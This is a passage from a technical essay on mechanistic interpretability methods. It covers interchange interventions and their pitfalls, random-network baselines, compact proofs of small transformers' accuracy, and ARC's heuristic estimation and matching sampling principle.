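The map φ can work like a lookup table. Because no two inputs share the same activations, φ can recover the input from the activations, compute whatever variable the algorithm uses, and store it in separate coordinates. If the coordinates after a swap still correspond to a real input, the network gives the right answer because it solves the task. If they don't, φ can map them to any unused activations that make the network produce the output the algorithm requires. The match is then perfect, even though φ is performing the algorithm's computation.

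The theorem shows that such a map exists but doesn't show that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps built from reversible neural networks. One experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm chooses the name using its one inner variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA.

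Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm matched models of every size with an IIA of 100% while their weights were still random. For the largest model, an eight-layer map stayed close to 100% throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

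The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because they do not solve the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) credits Sutter and colleagues with a proof about random networks, but the evidence for such networks is experimental.

The choice of map can also change what researchers conclude about a trained network. In another task, the input is four short vectors, and the network must decide whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. With linear maps, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the two comparisons were no longer available there. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. However, the most complex map also reached an IIA of over 80% in an untrained network.

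When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on different names in the Pythia experiment, IIA was low on the test names. The map had evidently learned something about particular names, not the general pattern. Test sentences with familiar names had not exposed this. A stricter test, on new kinds of input, can therefore catch some maps that perform the computation themselves, though passing it doesn't prove that a map is right.

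### Restricting the maps

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps and state which ones. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy. They cite growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, and a search limited to linear maps could miss it. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the Pythia model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

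A restriction chosen for the sake of human readers has a similar drawback. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the role of causality in interpretability, warns of a streetlight effect, in which researchers may overlook structure that affects a model's behaviour because it doesn't fit the form they prefer. The paper directs this criticism at the symmetry conditions of Barbiero and colleagues.

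Simple maps don't guarantee a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues considered only subsets of neurons, with no rotations, and still found 159 placements. Restricting the maps rules out lookup tables, but it doesn't settle which algorithm is correct when two fit through simple maps.

Uniqueness sometimes follows from assumptions about the data. Joshi and colleagues describe a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some concepts. If the concepts vary enough across the pairs, the method provably recovers them, up to order and scale. It can't separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together. This guarantee covers a model's concepts and not the algorithm that uses them, but it shows that a definite answer requires a stated assumption that someone can check against the data.

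### Naming the quantity

Researchers can also specify exactly what they want to know. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, and defines the task by three choices: a distribution μ over questions about the network, a set E of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

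Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 − L(e) if the questions are equally likely interchange interventions and D is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The task is identifiable if only one explanation in E has the lowest error, ignoring differences that the researcher declared irrelevant in advance.

Which circuit correctly describes a network can depend on the questions we ask about it. For example, a network might copy a bit X into two nodes, A and B, and output "A or B". A circuit consists of some of these nodes, with the others set to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the network's output exactly. Preferring the smallest leaves {A} and {B}, and since the two nodes play identical roles, there is no reasonable basis for choosing between them. If we also ask about interventions, only {A, B} is always correct. When X = 0 and we set A to 1, the network outputs 1 but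 the circuit {B} outputs 0, and {A} fails in the same way when we set B to 1.

If at least one explanation in E is exactly right, asking more questions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit. But in this example, we knew about both pathways, so we knew which interventions would separate them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that finding such interventions in larger networks is an open problem. The XOR network is a harder case because its 159 placements had already passed the interchange interventions that settle the example with A and B.

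Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the quantity they want to estimate, the interventions that would reveal it, and the explanations that the evidence can't tell apart. They distinguish three levels of claim and illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Example of a claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Refusals are predictable from these activations | Observation |
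| Intervention | Changing these activations changes how often the model refuses | Patching over a set of prompts |
| Counterfactual | For this prompt, a certain change would have led to a refusal | A model of what stays fixed |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret roughly half as stronger than the evidence allowed. For example, saying that a network "encodes" a concept may suggest more than a successful prediction supports. The researchers assigned common verbs to levels, so the figure partly reflects how the annotators understood those verbs. The researchers attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

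Networks may also be easier to study at the counterfactual level than this scheme suggests, because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't replay a patient's illness without the drug. Deciding which other activations to hold fixed is still difficult, because the answer can depend on that choice.

### Tests against random networks

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a study from 2009 in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons. The equivalent for interpretability is a method that finds an explanation in a network with random weights. The paper proposes to run the same method on B random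 networks and compute

p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

A small p means a random network would rarely do as well. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a label from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for the same layer in 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. Much of this information is already in the words and survives random layers, so the test measures what training has added.

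The test would reveal the problem with non-linear maps in the Pythia experiment. If every random network reaches an IIA of 100%, no trained network can score higher, so p equals 1. With linear maps, the trained 410-million-parameter model would probably pass the test, since the scores for these maps rose along with its performance.

But the test can't be used to choose between explanations of the same trained network. The 159 placements in the XOR network all have an IIA of 1, so each would get the same p. The result also depends on which weights are randomized. Randomizing all of them tests whether the explanation reflects training at all, while keeping the word embeddings and randomizing only the later layers tests whether those layers contribute anything.

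### Reporting what remains uncertain

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also criticises researchers for usually reporting IIA as a single number, although it comes from a sample of pairs and often from a search with random elements. Repeating the search and adding a confidence interval is easy and shows how much the score might vary, but not whether another algorithm would score just as well. The paper therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that fit, rather than an arbitrary one.

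Such a report can still answer some questions definitely. Joshi and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if it is the same under all the explanations that the evidence doesn't distinguish. In the network with nodes A and B, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} agree on the output for every input, so any of them can be used to predict it. They disagree about what happens if someone switches off A. An engineer who trusted the circuit {A} would expect this to disable the behaviour, but B would still produce it. The engineer therefore needs an intervention that distinguishes the circuits, since all three predict the output correctly.

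Méloux and colleagues accept that a unique explanation may not always be achievable, and may be unnecessary if the explanation serves its purpose. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different entities but make the same predictions. The comparison holds only for explanations that agree under every possible intervention. If two algorithms agree only under the interventions tried so far, a further experiment might still tell them apart.

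Of the four replies, requiring simple maps and testing on random networks help identify explanations that succeed because of the method, while asking precise questions and reporting honestly help show which explanations remain. In a network small enough to enumerate, this can lead to a single answer, as it does for A and B. For a language model, researchers can support a claim such as "this algorithm predicts the effect of these swaps on these prompts, with linear maps and this error rate", but not yet the claim that the model uses that algorithm.

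## Does understanding a network make proofs about it shorter?

Interchange interventions test whether an explanation predicts a network's outputs. One can also test how much the explanation shortens a proof about the network. In the two-neuron example, knowing that the second neuron cancels the growth of the first reduced the proof of f ≤ 1 to two cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned this idea into a method and tried it on small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

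### A bound computed from the weights

Their theorems have the form

average of s(l, M(t)) over (t, l) drawn from D ≥ b,

where M is the model, t is an input, l is its correct label, D is a distribution over labelled inputs and s is a score. If s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is the model's accuracy. Gross and colleagues use this score and make all inputs equally likely.

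A proof consists of a program C, which reads the weights and returns a number, and a general argument Q that C(M′) is no higher than the accuracy of M′ for every model M′ of the same architecture. Running C on the trained model M then gives a lower bound on its accuracy, b = C(M). Q is written once and holds for any weights, but anyone checking the bound for a particular model has to go through the run of C. Gross and colleagues therefore measure the length of a proof by the number of additions and multiplications in that run. They do not count the time people spend studying the network to design C.

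Some choices of C require no understanding of the model. A program that always returns 0 is valid but useless. A program that runs the model on every input returns the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. A program that runs the model on only half of the inputs and counts the rest as wrong can prove an accuracy of at most 50%. In an interview with Filan, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross described this trade-off as the baseline. An explanation helps if it leads to a shorter proof than the baseline for the same bound.

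The program computes the effect of the parts that the explanation covers and uses the worst case for everything else. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation, except that the unexplained parts get whatever values would do the most harm instead of being set to zero or to their mean. If the answer is still right, it is right for every value those parts could take. A false explanation therefore leads to a low bound, but the theorem is still true.

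Q treats the weights and activations as exact real numbers, and Gross and colleagues leave rounding errors to future work.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

The experiments used 151 transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP, and vectors with 32 entries. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

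Three tables of 64 × 64 entries describe almost everything such a model does. The attention table, or QK circuit, gives the head's score for each number it might attend to, given the last number in the sequence. The copying table, or OV circuit, shows how attending to a number changes the logit of each possible answer. The third table, for the direct path, shows how the last number affects the logits without passing through the head. The positions of the numbers have little effect.

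When a number goes up by one, the head's score for it rises by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention weight by e^1.24, or about 3.4. The copying table then favours whichever number the head attends to. In the sequence (10, 20, 50, 49), the head puts about 77% of its attention on 50 and 23% on 49, so the logit of 50 rises most. Sequences such as (49, 49, 50, 49) are harder, because the three 49s together draw almost as much attention as the 50.

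The last number hardly affects the ranking, so the attention table is close to rank one, meaning that each entry is nearly a row factor times a column factor. Singular value decomposition splits any table into rank-one pieces and measures the size of each. In these models, the largest piece of the attention table had an average size of 7,800 and the second largest had a size of 13. The row factors of the largest piece are almost constant, and its column factors increase with the number.

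### Fewer cases to check

The model is right if every wrong answer has a lower logit than the right one. For a given wrong answer, let d_t be the amount by which attending to the number t favours it over the right answer. Let w_t be the attention weight of t before softmax divides by the total, and let c be the contribution of the direct path. If we ignore positions, the wrong answer loses when

(Σ w_t d_t) / (Σ w_t) + c < 0, or equivalently Σ w_t (d_t + c) < 0,

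where each sum runs over the four numbers in the sequence. Each number adds its own term, so the sum is at most what it would be if we replaced the less harmful of the two middle-sized or small numbers with the more harmful one. For example, if the model is right on (3, 3, 60, 25) and on (17, 17, 60, 25), it must also be right on (3, 17, 60, 25).

The program therefore needs to check only the largest number, the last number and one other, assuming the worst order. The number of such triples grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. According to Gross, the proof requires only the insight that the model finds the answer by attending to a single token.

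Sub-cubic proofs use only two of the three numbers at a time. They group together all numbers that are at least some gap g below the largest, use the worst case for that group, and count most sequences with a number inside the gap as wrong. The gaps are usually between 1 and 5, and relying on them leaves about 6.9% of sequences unproved. The proof includes a table of gaps. The obvious way to compute this table takes longer than brute force, but the proof can still be short because checking the gaps takes little computation.

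Handling two numbers at a time loses information in a similar way to interval arithmetic. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), where f = y, g = −y, and y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate minima gives 0 − 10 = −10. A refinement avoids this by averaging g over z, adding the average to f before taking the minimum, and bounding the rest of g separately. Here it gives exactly 0.

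Another type of proof replaces the attention table with its leading rank-one pieces and bounds the error. The table below shows the main results, averaged over the 151 models. The last column gives the number of values a proof must look up because the explanation does not supply them. For brute force, these are 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ in total.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained values |
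|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 0.9992 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 0.9531 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 0.702 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, without the refinement | 2^21 | 0.349 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention table | 2^22 | 0.675 | 2^12 |
| Low-rank attention table, cheaper error bound | 2^21 | 0.316 | 2^12 |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. But the brute-force figure is probably too high, since it amounts to about eight million operations per sequence for a model with only 8,320 parameters. At a more plausible 100,000 operations per sequence, the cubic proof would still take about 50,000 times fewer operations.

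The advantage over brute force grows with sequence length. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4%.

Further savings in computation are much smaller and come with a larger loss of accuracy. The sub-cubic proof needs only 16 times less computation than the cubic one, and its bound is 25 points lower. The low-rank proof uses the most detailed knowledge of the attention table, but in a model of this size it needs as much computation as the sub-cubic proof. It would save computation only in wider models with larger vocabularies.

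### Why small errors lead to weak bounds

The attention table is the product of four matrices: the embedding of the last number, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding of the number it attends to. To avoid multiplying them out in full, a proof can separate the leading pieces of each matrix and bound the effect of the rest. The leftovers look like random noise, and in the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, multiplying them out changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. By comparison, raising a number by one changes its score by about 7. Both figures are taken before the model divides the scores by √32.

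Without multiplying everything out, it is hard to prove that the effect is this small.

| How the proof bounds the leftover effect | Bound |
|---|---|
| Exact value, from the full product | 1.85 |
| Best bound that multiplies out only some of the matrices | 5.66 |
| Product of the four largest singular values, times √2 | about 43 |
| Row-by-row bound that multiplies out none of them | 97 |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms, times √2 | 2,732 |

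The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It takes little computation, but it doesn't capture the direction in which the matrix acts.

An error of 97 is as large as the effect of raising a number by about 14. A proof with this bound can therefore guarantee that the largest number gets the most attention only if all smaller numbers are at least 14 below it. This is true of about 40% of sequences, which roughly explains why the low-rank proof that takes the least computation establishes an accuracy of only 0.316.

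The bounds are loose because they allow for the worst combination of errors. If we add 1,000 unrelated errors of +0.01 or −0.01, most cancel and the total is typically about 0.3. A proof that uses only the errors' sizes must allow for a total of 10. As with other verifiers, this gap grows with the network's depth, even if the actual errors stay small. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

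One remedy is to estimate the average effect of the noise instead of the worst case, but the noise may have some structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the leftover matrices with random values of similar size, the largest difference averaged about 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The actual value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so an estimate that assumed pure randomness would have been too low. They suggest that training tolerates larger errors for larger numbers because, when the largest number in a sequence is larger, it is usually further ahead of the others.

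### Rival explanations of group networks

Researchers can also use proofs to compare two explanations of the same network. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks that learn to combine permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement of objects, and doing two in a row gives another permutation. The permutations of five objects form a group called S₅, which has 120 members and therefore 14,400 pairs to combine. The network takes two permutations x and y and must output their product xy.

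Earlier researchers had proposed two explanations of such networks. Chughtai and colleagues argued that the networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues argued that the neurons respond to cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the whole group. Wu and colleagues found that both had described real properties of single neurons but not fully explained how the neurons work together.

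In their own explanation, the network uses a small set of vectors that the group permutes. For S₅, the simplest such set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. For S₄, the group of permutations of four objects, the vectors can form the corners of a tetrahedron. There is at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors (b, b′), and together these neurons give a possible answer z the score

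F(z) = −Σ (b · σb′) ReLU(a · (b − b′)), with σ = x⁻¹zy⁻¹.

Here a is a fixed vector, the sum runs over all pairs, and the permutation σ moves b′ to the vector σb′. If z is the right answer, σ is the identity.

The right answer gets the highest score for S₅ because of the dot products between the five vectors. If each vector has length 1, its dot product is 1 with itself and −1/4 with any other. When b = b′, the ReLU is zero, so only pairs of different vectors contribute. For the right answer, each of these pairs has a dot product of −1/4, the lowest possible value, which gives the highest possible score because the sum has a minus sign in front. A wrong answer moves some b′ onto a different vector b, which makes that dot product 1 and lowers the score if the ReLU for the pair is positive. At least one such pair has a positive ReLU if a has a different dot product with each of the five vectors.

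The score depends on x, y and z only through σ, so one run of the idealised network gives the right answer's lead for all 14,400 pairs. The verifier then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the ideal lead is 5 and the difference can be at most 3, the real network must be right, but if the difference could be as large as 6, the verifier counts the pair as wrong.

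Wu and colleagues used their interpretation of networks trained on S₅ to build a verifier, which they tested on 100 such networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but for about half its bound was near zero, even though all of the networks were almost always right. The average bound was 50.4%. A verifier based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for every network.

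Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found two ways a network could depart from their explanation. The vector a could vary from neuron to neuron, or some pairs of vectors could have no neuron. Of the 100 networks, 45 had at least one of these faults. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%, so the faulty networks contributed almost nothing to the overall average. Wu and colleagues looked for these faults only after seeing which proofs had failed, so a test on new networks would be more convincing. But anyone can check the weights for both faults without running the verifier.

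The failure of the coset verifier is weaker evidence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessarily strong, and that the step from an informal explanation to a proof is itself informal. The coset pattern appears in all the networks they examined, but the explanation lacks a precise account of how the neurons combine, so the proof has to assume the worst case for that step.

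Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation with a series of interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be correct, and the results still favored it, so interventions would not have revealed the problem. On this task, a good bound was stronger support for an explanation than a successful intervention.

The new explanation also accounts for why networks trained on S₅ learn one four-dimensional representation of the group much more often than another of the same dimension, although the proof did not require this. The more common one needs only five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons.

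### Modular addition as an integral

Networks that add numbers modulo p, such as the transformer with p = 113 from the previous section, represent each number as an angle. Researchers already knew this, but Gross told Filan that they had not examined the seemingly random weights in the middle of the network. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross found that the neurons there approximate an integral.

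An idealised network shows how this works. Let θ_a = 2πka/p be the angle for the number a, with a fixed whole number k. A neuron with phase φ computes ReLU(cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ)) and contributes to the logit of the answer c with weight cos(θ_c + 2φ). The sum of the two cosines is

2 cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2) · cos(u + φ), with u = (θ_a + θ_b)/2.

The first factor is the same for every neuron. If there are very many neurons and their phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding their contributions amounts to computing the integral

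∫ ReLU(cos(u + φ)) cos(θ_c + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(θ_a + θ_b − θ_c).

The integral runs over the whole circle, so shifting φ by u doesn't change the integral's value. This moves a, b and c outside the integral and leaves the constant 2/3. If the first factor is negative, the ReLU selects the other half of the circle, and the result is the same. For a prime p, the logit is highest when c equals a + b modulo p, unless the first factor is zero. The proof only requires the constant to be positive. It doesn't explain why training produces such waves, which is a question about the learning algorithm.

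A real network has a limited number of neurons, and each acts like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. The proof must bound the error of this approximation. Gross told Filan that the computation needed to check this part of the network grows roughly with the number of its parameters plus the number of inputs, whereas with brute force it grows with the product of the two. He also said that the bounds are not very tight. The network's overestimates and underestimates evidently cancel, but the researchers could not explain why they cancel so well, so the proof has to add them up.

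### Does proof length measure understanding?

Gross prefers proof length to simpler measures because it is harder to satisfy with a trivial explanation. The whole network is always a faithful circuit, but using it as an explanation saves no work in a proof. "The model outputs the largest number" is a short and almost perfect summary of the transformers' behaviour, but it does not describe how they compute the answer. A proof that uses this summary still has to connect it to the weights, and the work this takes shows how much the summary leaves out. Gross also told Filan that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof, he found something about the network that he had not understood.

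But the accuracy bound also depends on the skill of whoever designs the proof. The low-rank proof established an accuracy of at least 0.284 with a simple bound on the leftover errors, and at least 0.675 for the same models with a more careful one. Both versions needed about the same amount of computation and left the same number of values unexplained. Most of the improvement came from better inequalities rather than a different account of how the models work. A weak accuracy bound may therefore mean that nobody has yet found a good way to use the explanation.

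Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs leave fewer values unexplained, and they interpret this as a link between brevity and understanding. Part of this link follows from how proof length is measured, since a proof that looks up more values takes more operations. The relation between faithfulness and the bound is more informative. Among proofs that replace the attention table with a rank-one table, the bound was higher for models whose attention table was closer to rank one, although this closeness explained only 41% of the variation in the clearest case.

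Across all types of proof, however, more detailed explanations go with weaker bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression, since a shorter description of a network usually loses some detail. We therefore can't rank explanations by the bound or the proof length alone. One explanation is clearly better than another only if it gives a higher bound with a proof of the same length, or the same bound with a shorter proof.

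A proof also requires more than many people mean by understanding. Gross compares it to explaining how a person grows. A biologist can describe the processes of growth without showing that no molecule in the body acts as a poison, but a proof that the person will grow would have to rule out every poison. By this standard, he says, current interpretability does very badly, even though it has made interesting discoveries about how networks can work. The stricter standard may matter to a user who needs a guarantee but not to a scientist who wants to know the main mechanism.

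Readers may also learn nothing new from a short proof. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights. Proofs were more instructive for the group networks, where failed attempts led Wu and colleagues to structure they had missed. A short proof with a high bound is good evidence that an explanation captures how a network works, but a poor bound is much less informative.

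### Proofs that machines find

AI systems can now write formal proofs that a computer checks. This could reduce the work of finding compact proofs without changing the computation needed to check them. For example, the group verifier takes a label for each neuron as input, and the sub-cubic proof takes a table of gaps. A machine could search for such inputs for months without making the proof any longer. It could also write the general argument Q in a formal language, which would remove the risk of mistakes in a pen-and-paper proof.

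Running C on the weights would take as long as before unless the machine found a better program, and for structureless noise there may not be one. Gross gives the example of random vectors in many dimensions, which are almost always nearly at right angles to one another. The obvious way to confirm this is to compute the dot product of every pair, and he says that a much faster method would solve open problems in theoretical computer science. The alternative to searching for a better program is to change the network so that its errors are small or follow a pattern. Gross was advising projects that tried to suppress the errors by further training.

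He also described a project to produce most of a proof automatically with a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of all layers at once. The proof would first compute the model's performance as if the crosscoder were exact. It would then bound the error by running features through the network in pairs, which takes about one run of the model per pair. With 10,000 features, that is about 50 million runs, which could still take less compute than running the model on every input in a very large data set.

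Gross expected the resulting bounds to be useless as guarantees, because the errors would grow too quickly from layer to layer. He hoped instead to find which pairs of features contribute most to the error, since these are where the explanation is incomplete.

Proofs could also help people judge explanations that AI systems produce. When a language model labels another model's neurons, people can't easily tell how far to trust the labels. If it had to supply a program C and an argument Q instead, people could use a checker to confirm the bound and count the operations without having to trust the system that wrote them. The transformers that find the largest of four numbers would be a suitable test. An AI system could look for a proof that establishes an accuracy above 0.95 in fewer than 2^25 operations. If it succeeded, researchers could check whether people who read the proof predict the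 models' mistakes better than people who have read only the current explanation.

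## Can an estimate stand in for a proof?

A proof about a network has to allow for the worst combination of its small errors, even when most of them cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that supported the work on compact proofs, considers such guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes keeping the explanation without the guarantee. A program still computes a number from the weights, but the number is a best guess at the model's average behaviour rather than a bound on it. ARC now calls such a guess a mechanistic estimate.

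### The presumption of independence

An estimator needs a rule for handling whatever nobody has analysed. ARC's rule, the presumption of independence, is to treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. The name comes from *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022).

Suppose a network multiplies ReLU(X) by ReLU(Y), where X and Y each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each ReLU has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The average of their product depends on how X and Y are related. If X and Y are independent, it is the product of the two averages, 1/(2π).

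| Relation between X and Y | Average of ReLU(X) · ReLU(Y) |
|---|---|
| Independent (the default) | 0.159 |
| Jointly normal with correlation 0.5 | 0.304 |
| Equal | 0.5 |
| Opposite (Y = −X) | 0 |

If X and Y are equal, the product of their ReLUs is X² half the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is half the variance. If Y = −X, one of the two ReLUs is always zero, so the product is always zero.

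A proof that used only the separate distributions of X and Y could show only that the average lies between 0 and 0.5. The presumption of independence gives an estimate of 0.159, which an argument about the correlation then revises. ARC calls such estimates defeasible, meaning that they can be revised when someone finds more structure. Mathematicians already reason like this about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but that is the natural guess without a reason to expect a pattern.

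A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a model and some arguments about its structure, and returns an estimate. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) describes one for transformers that output the largest of several numbers, the task that Gross and colleagues used for their proofs. It roughly follows their cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the results are much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved lower bounds are. The comparison is loose because Wu estimates the average probability that the model assigns to the right answer, and only for sequences without repeated numbers. This leaves out some of the hardest sequences, such as (49, 49, 50, 49).

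### Surprise accounting

A proof can be judged by its length and its bound. For heuristic explanations, ARC proposes surprise accounting, which measures how unlikely a phenomenon still looks once we have the explanation. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin that lands heads has a surprise of one bit. The total is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation.

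The first term counts the facts in the explanation that could have been otherwise, so it corresponds to proof length. The second corresponds to how loose the bound is.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates whose eight inputs feed two halves joined by a final OR gate. The circuit outputs "true" for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noticing the final OR gate adds one bit of surprise but reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, because an OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time.

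| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The last row explains the behaviour completely. Swapping AND with OR and negating the inputs turns a circuit into its own negation, so the two halves of the circuit always give opposite outputs, and "A or not A" is always true. The pattern of NOT gates uses 15 bits and saves about 15, so it gains almost nothing by itself, but it is necessary for the final step.

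Surprise accounting also suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. The total surprise should match the amount of selection, in bits, that went into producing the phenomenon. If a designer or a training process had to fix about 23 binary choices to get this behaviour, an explanation with 23 bits of surprise leaves nothing more to explain. By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of facts that a network has memorised, unless an account of how the network generalises has a lower total.

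The count depends on judgement, though, because someone has to decide which facts to treat as coin tosses and how likely each one was. This is easy for a circuit that ARC's researcher built himself. For a trained model, nobody knows exactly how many bits of selection training applied, although the number of bits needed to store the weights is an upper limit.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC has increasingly turned to a simpler test, which compares an estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of compute. Running a model on N random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of V/N, where V is the variance of the output. Sampling requires no understanding of the model, so an explanation that can't match its accuracy has little practical value as an estimate.

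ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how structure might help. Suppose a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case, whereas about three million runs are enough to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher, so the estimate depends on the conditions actually being independent.

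The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. In its first formulation, every architecture has an estimator G, and for any weights θ there is an explanation A, no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

- G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the model;
- the squared error of G is at most ε²V;
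- G is mechanistic.

This formulation fails because A can simply state the answer. The average output is a single number, which G could copy without using any of the model's structure. To prevent this, ARC gives the model two inputs, a context c and an ordinary input x. G must now estimate the average over x for a randomly chosen c, and its error must satisfy

average over c of [G(θ, A, c, ε) − average over x of M(c, x)]² ≤ ε² · average over c of V(c),

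where V(c) is the variance of the output over x in context c. With a context of 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ different averages, far more than A has room to list. G therefore has to work out the answer for the context it receives.

The word "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. Loosely, the estimate must follow from the model's structure and not from the assumption that observed cases are typical. Suppose the available argument suggests an average of 0, but G runs the model on a hundred n-bit inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate 1, while a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ because it has no argument connecting these inputs to the rest. ARC believes that if the model always outputs 1, there is a short explanation for it. This belief is related to ARC's no-coincidence conjecture. Without the third condition, ordinary sampling would meet the standard by definition,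 so the principle's interest depends on a term that its proponents apply by judgement.

An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain", in which an explaining algorithm follows the training run and builds up A as training builds up the weights, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error is then averaged over the random choices made in training as well as over contexts. If finding the explanation took as long as training, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe.

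ARC aims only to match sampling in the general case because some models contain randomness that no argument can remove. Suppose a circuit's output depends on ten of its input bits in no discernible pattern. An estimator with time for 512 runs can check half of the 1,024 cases and guess 0.5 for each of the others. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give, a modest improvement. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

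### Cumulant propagation

The most developed result so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons with L hidden layers of n neurons each. The weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard normal. The estimator receives the weights of one network and must estimate that network's average output over these inputs. Most theory of random networks instead fixes an input and averages over the weights.

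The method tracks cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from normal. The version that uses only the first two orders has four steps.

1. Start with the inputs. Every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
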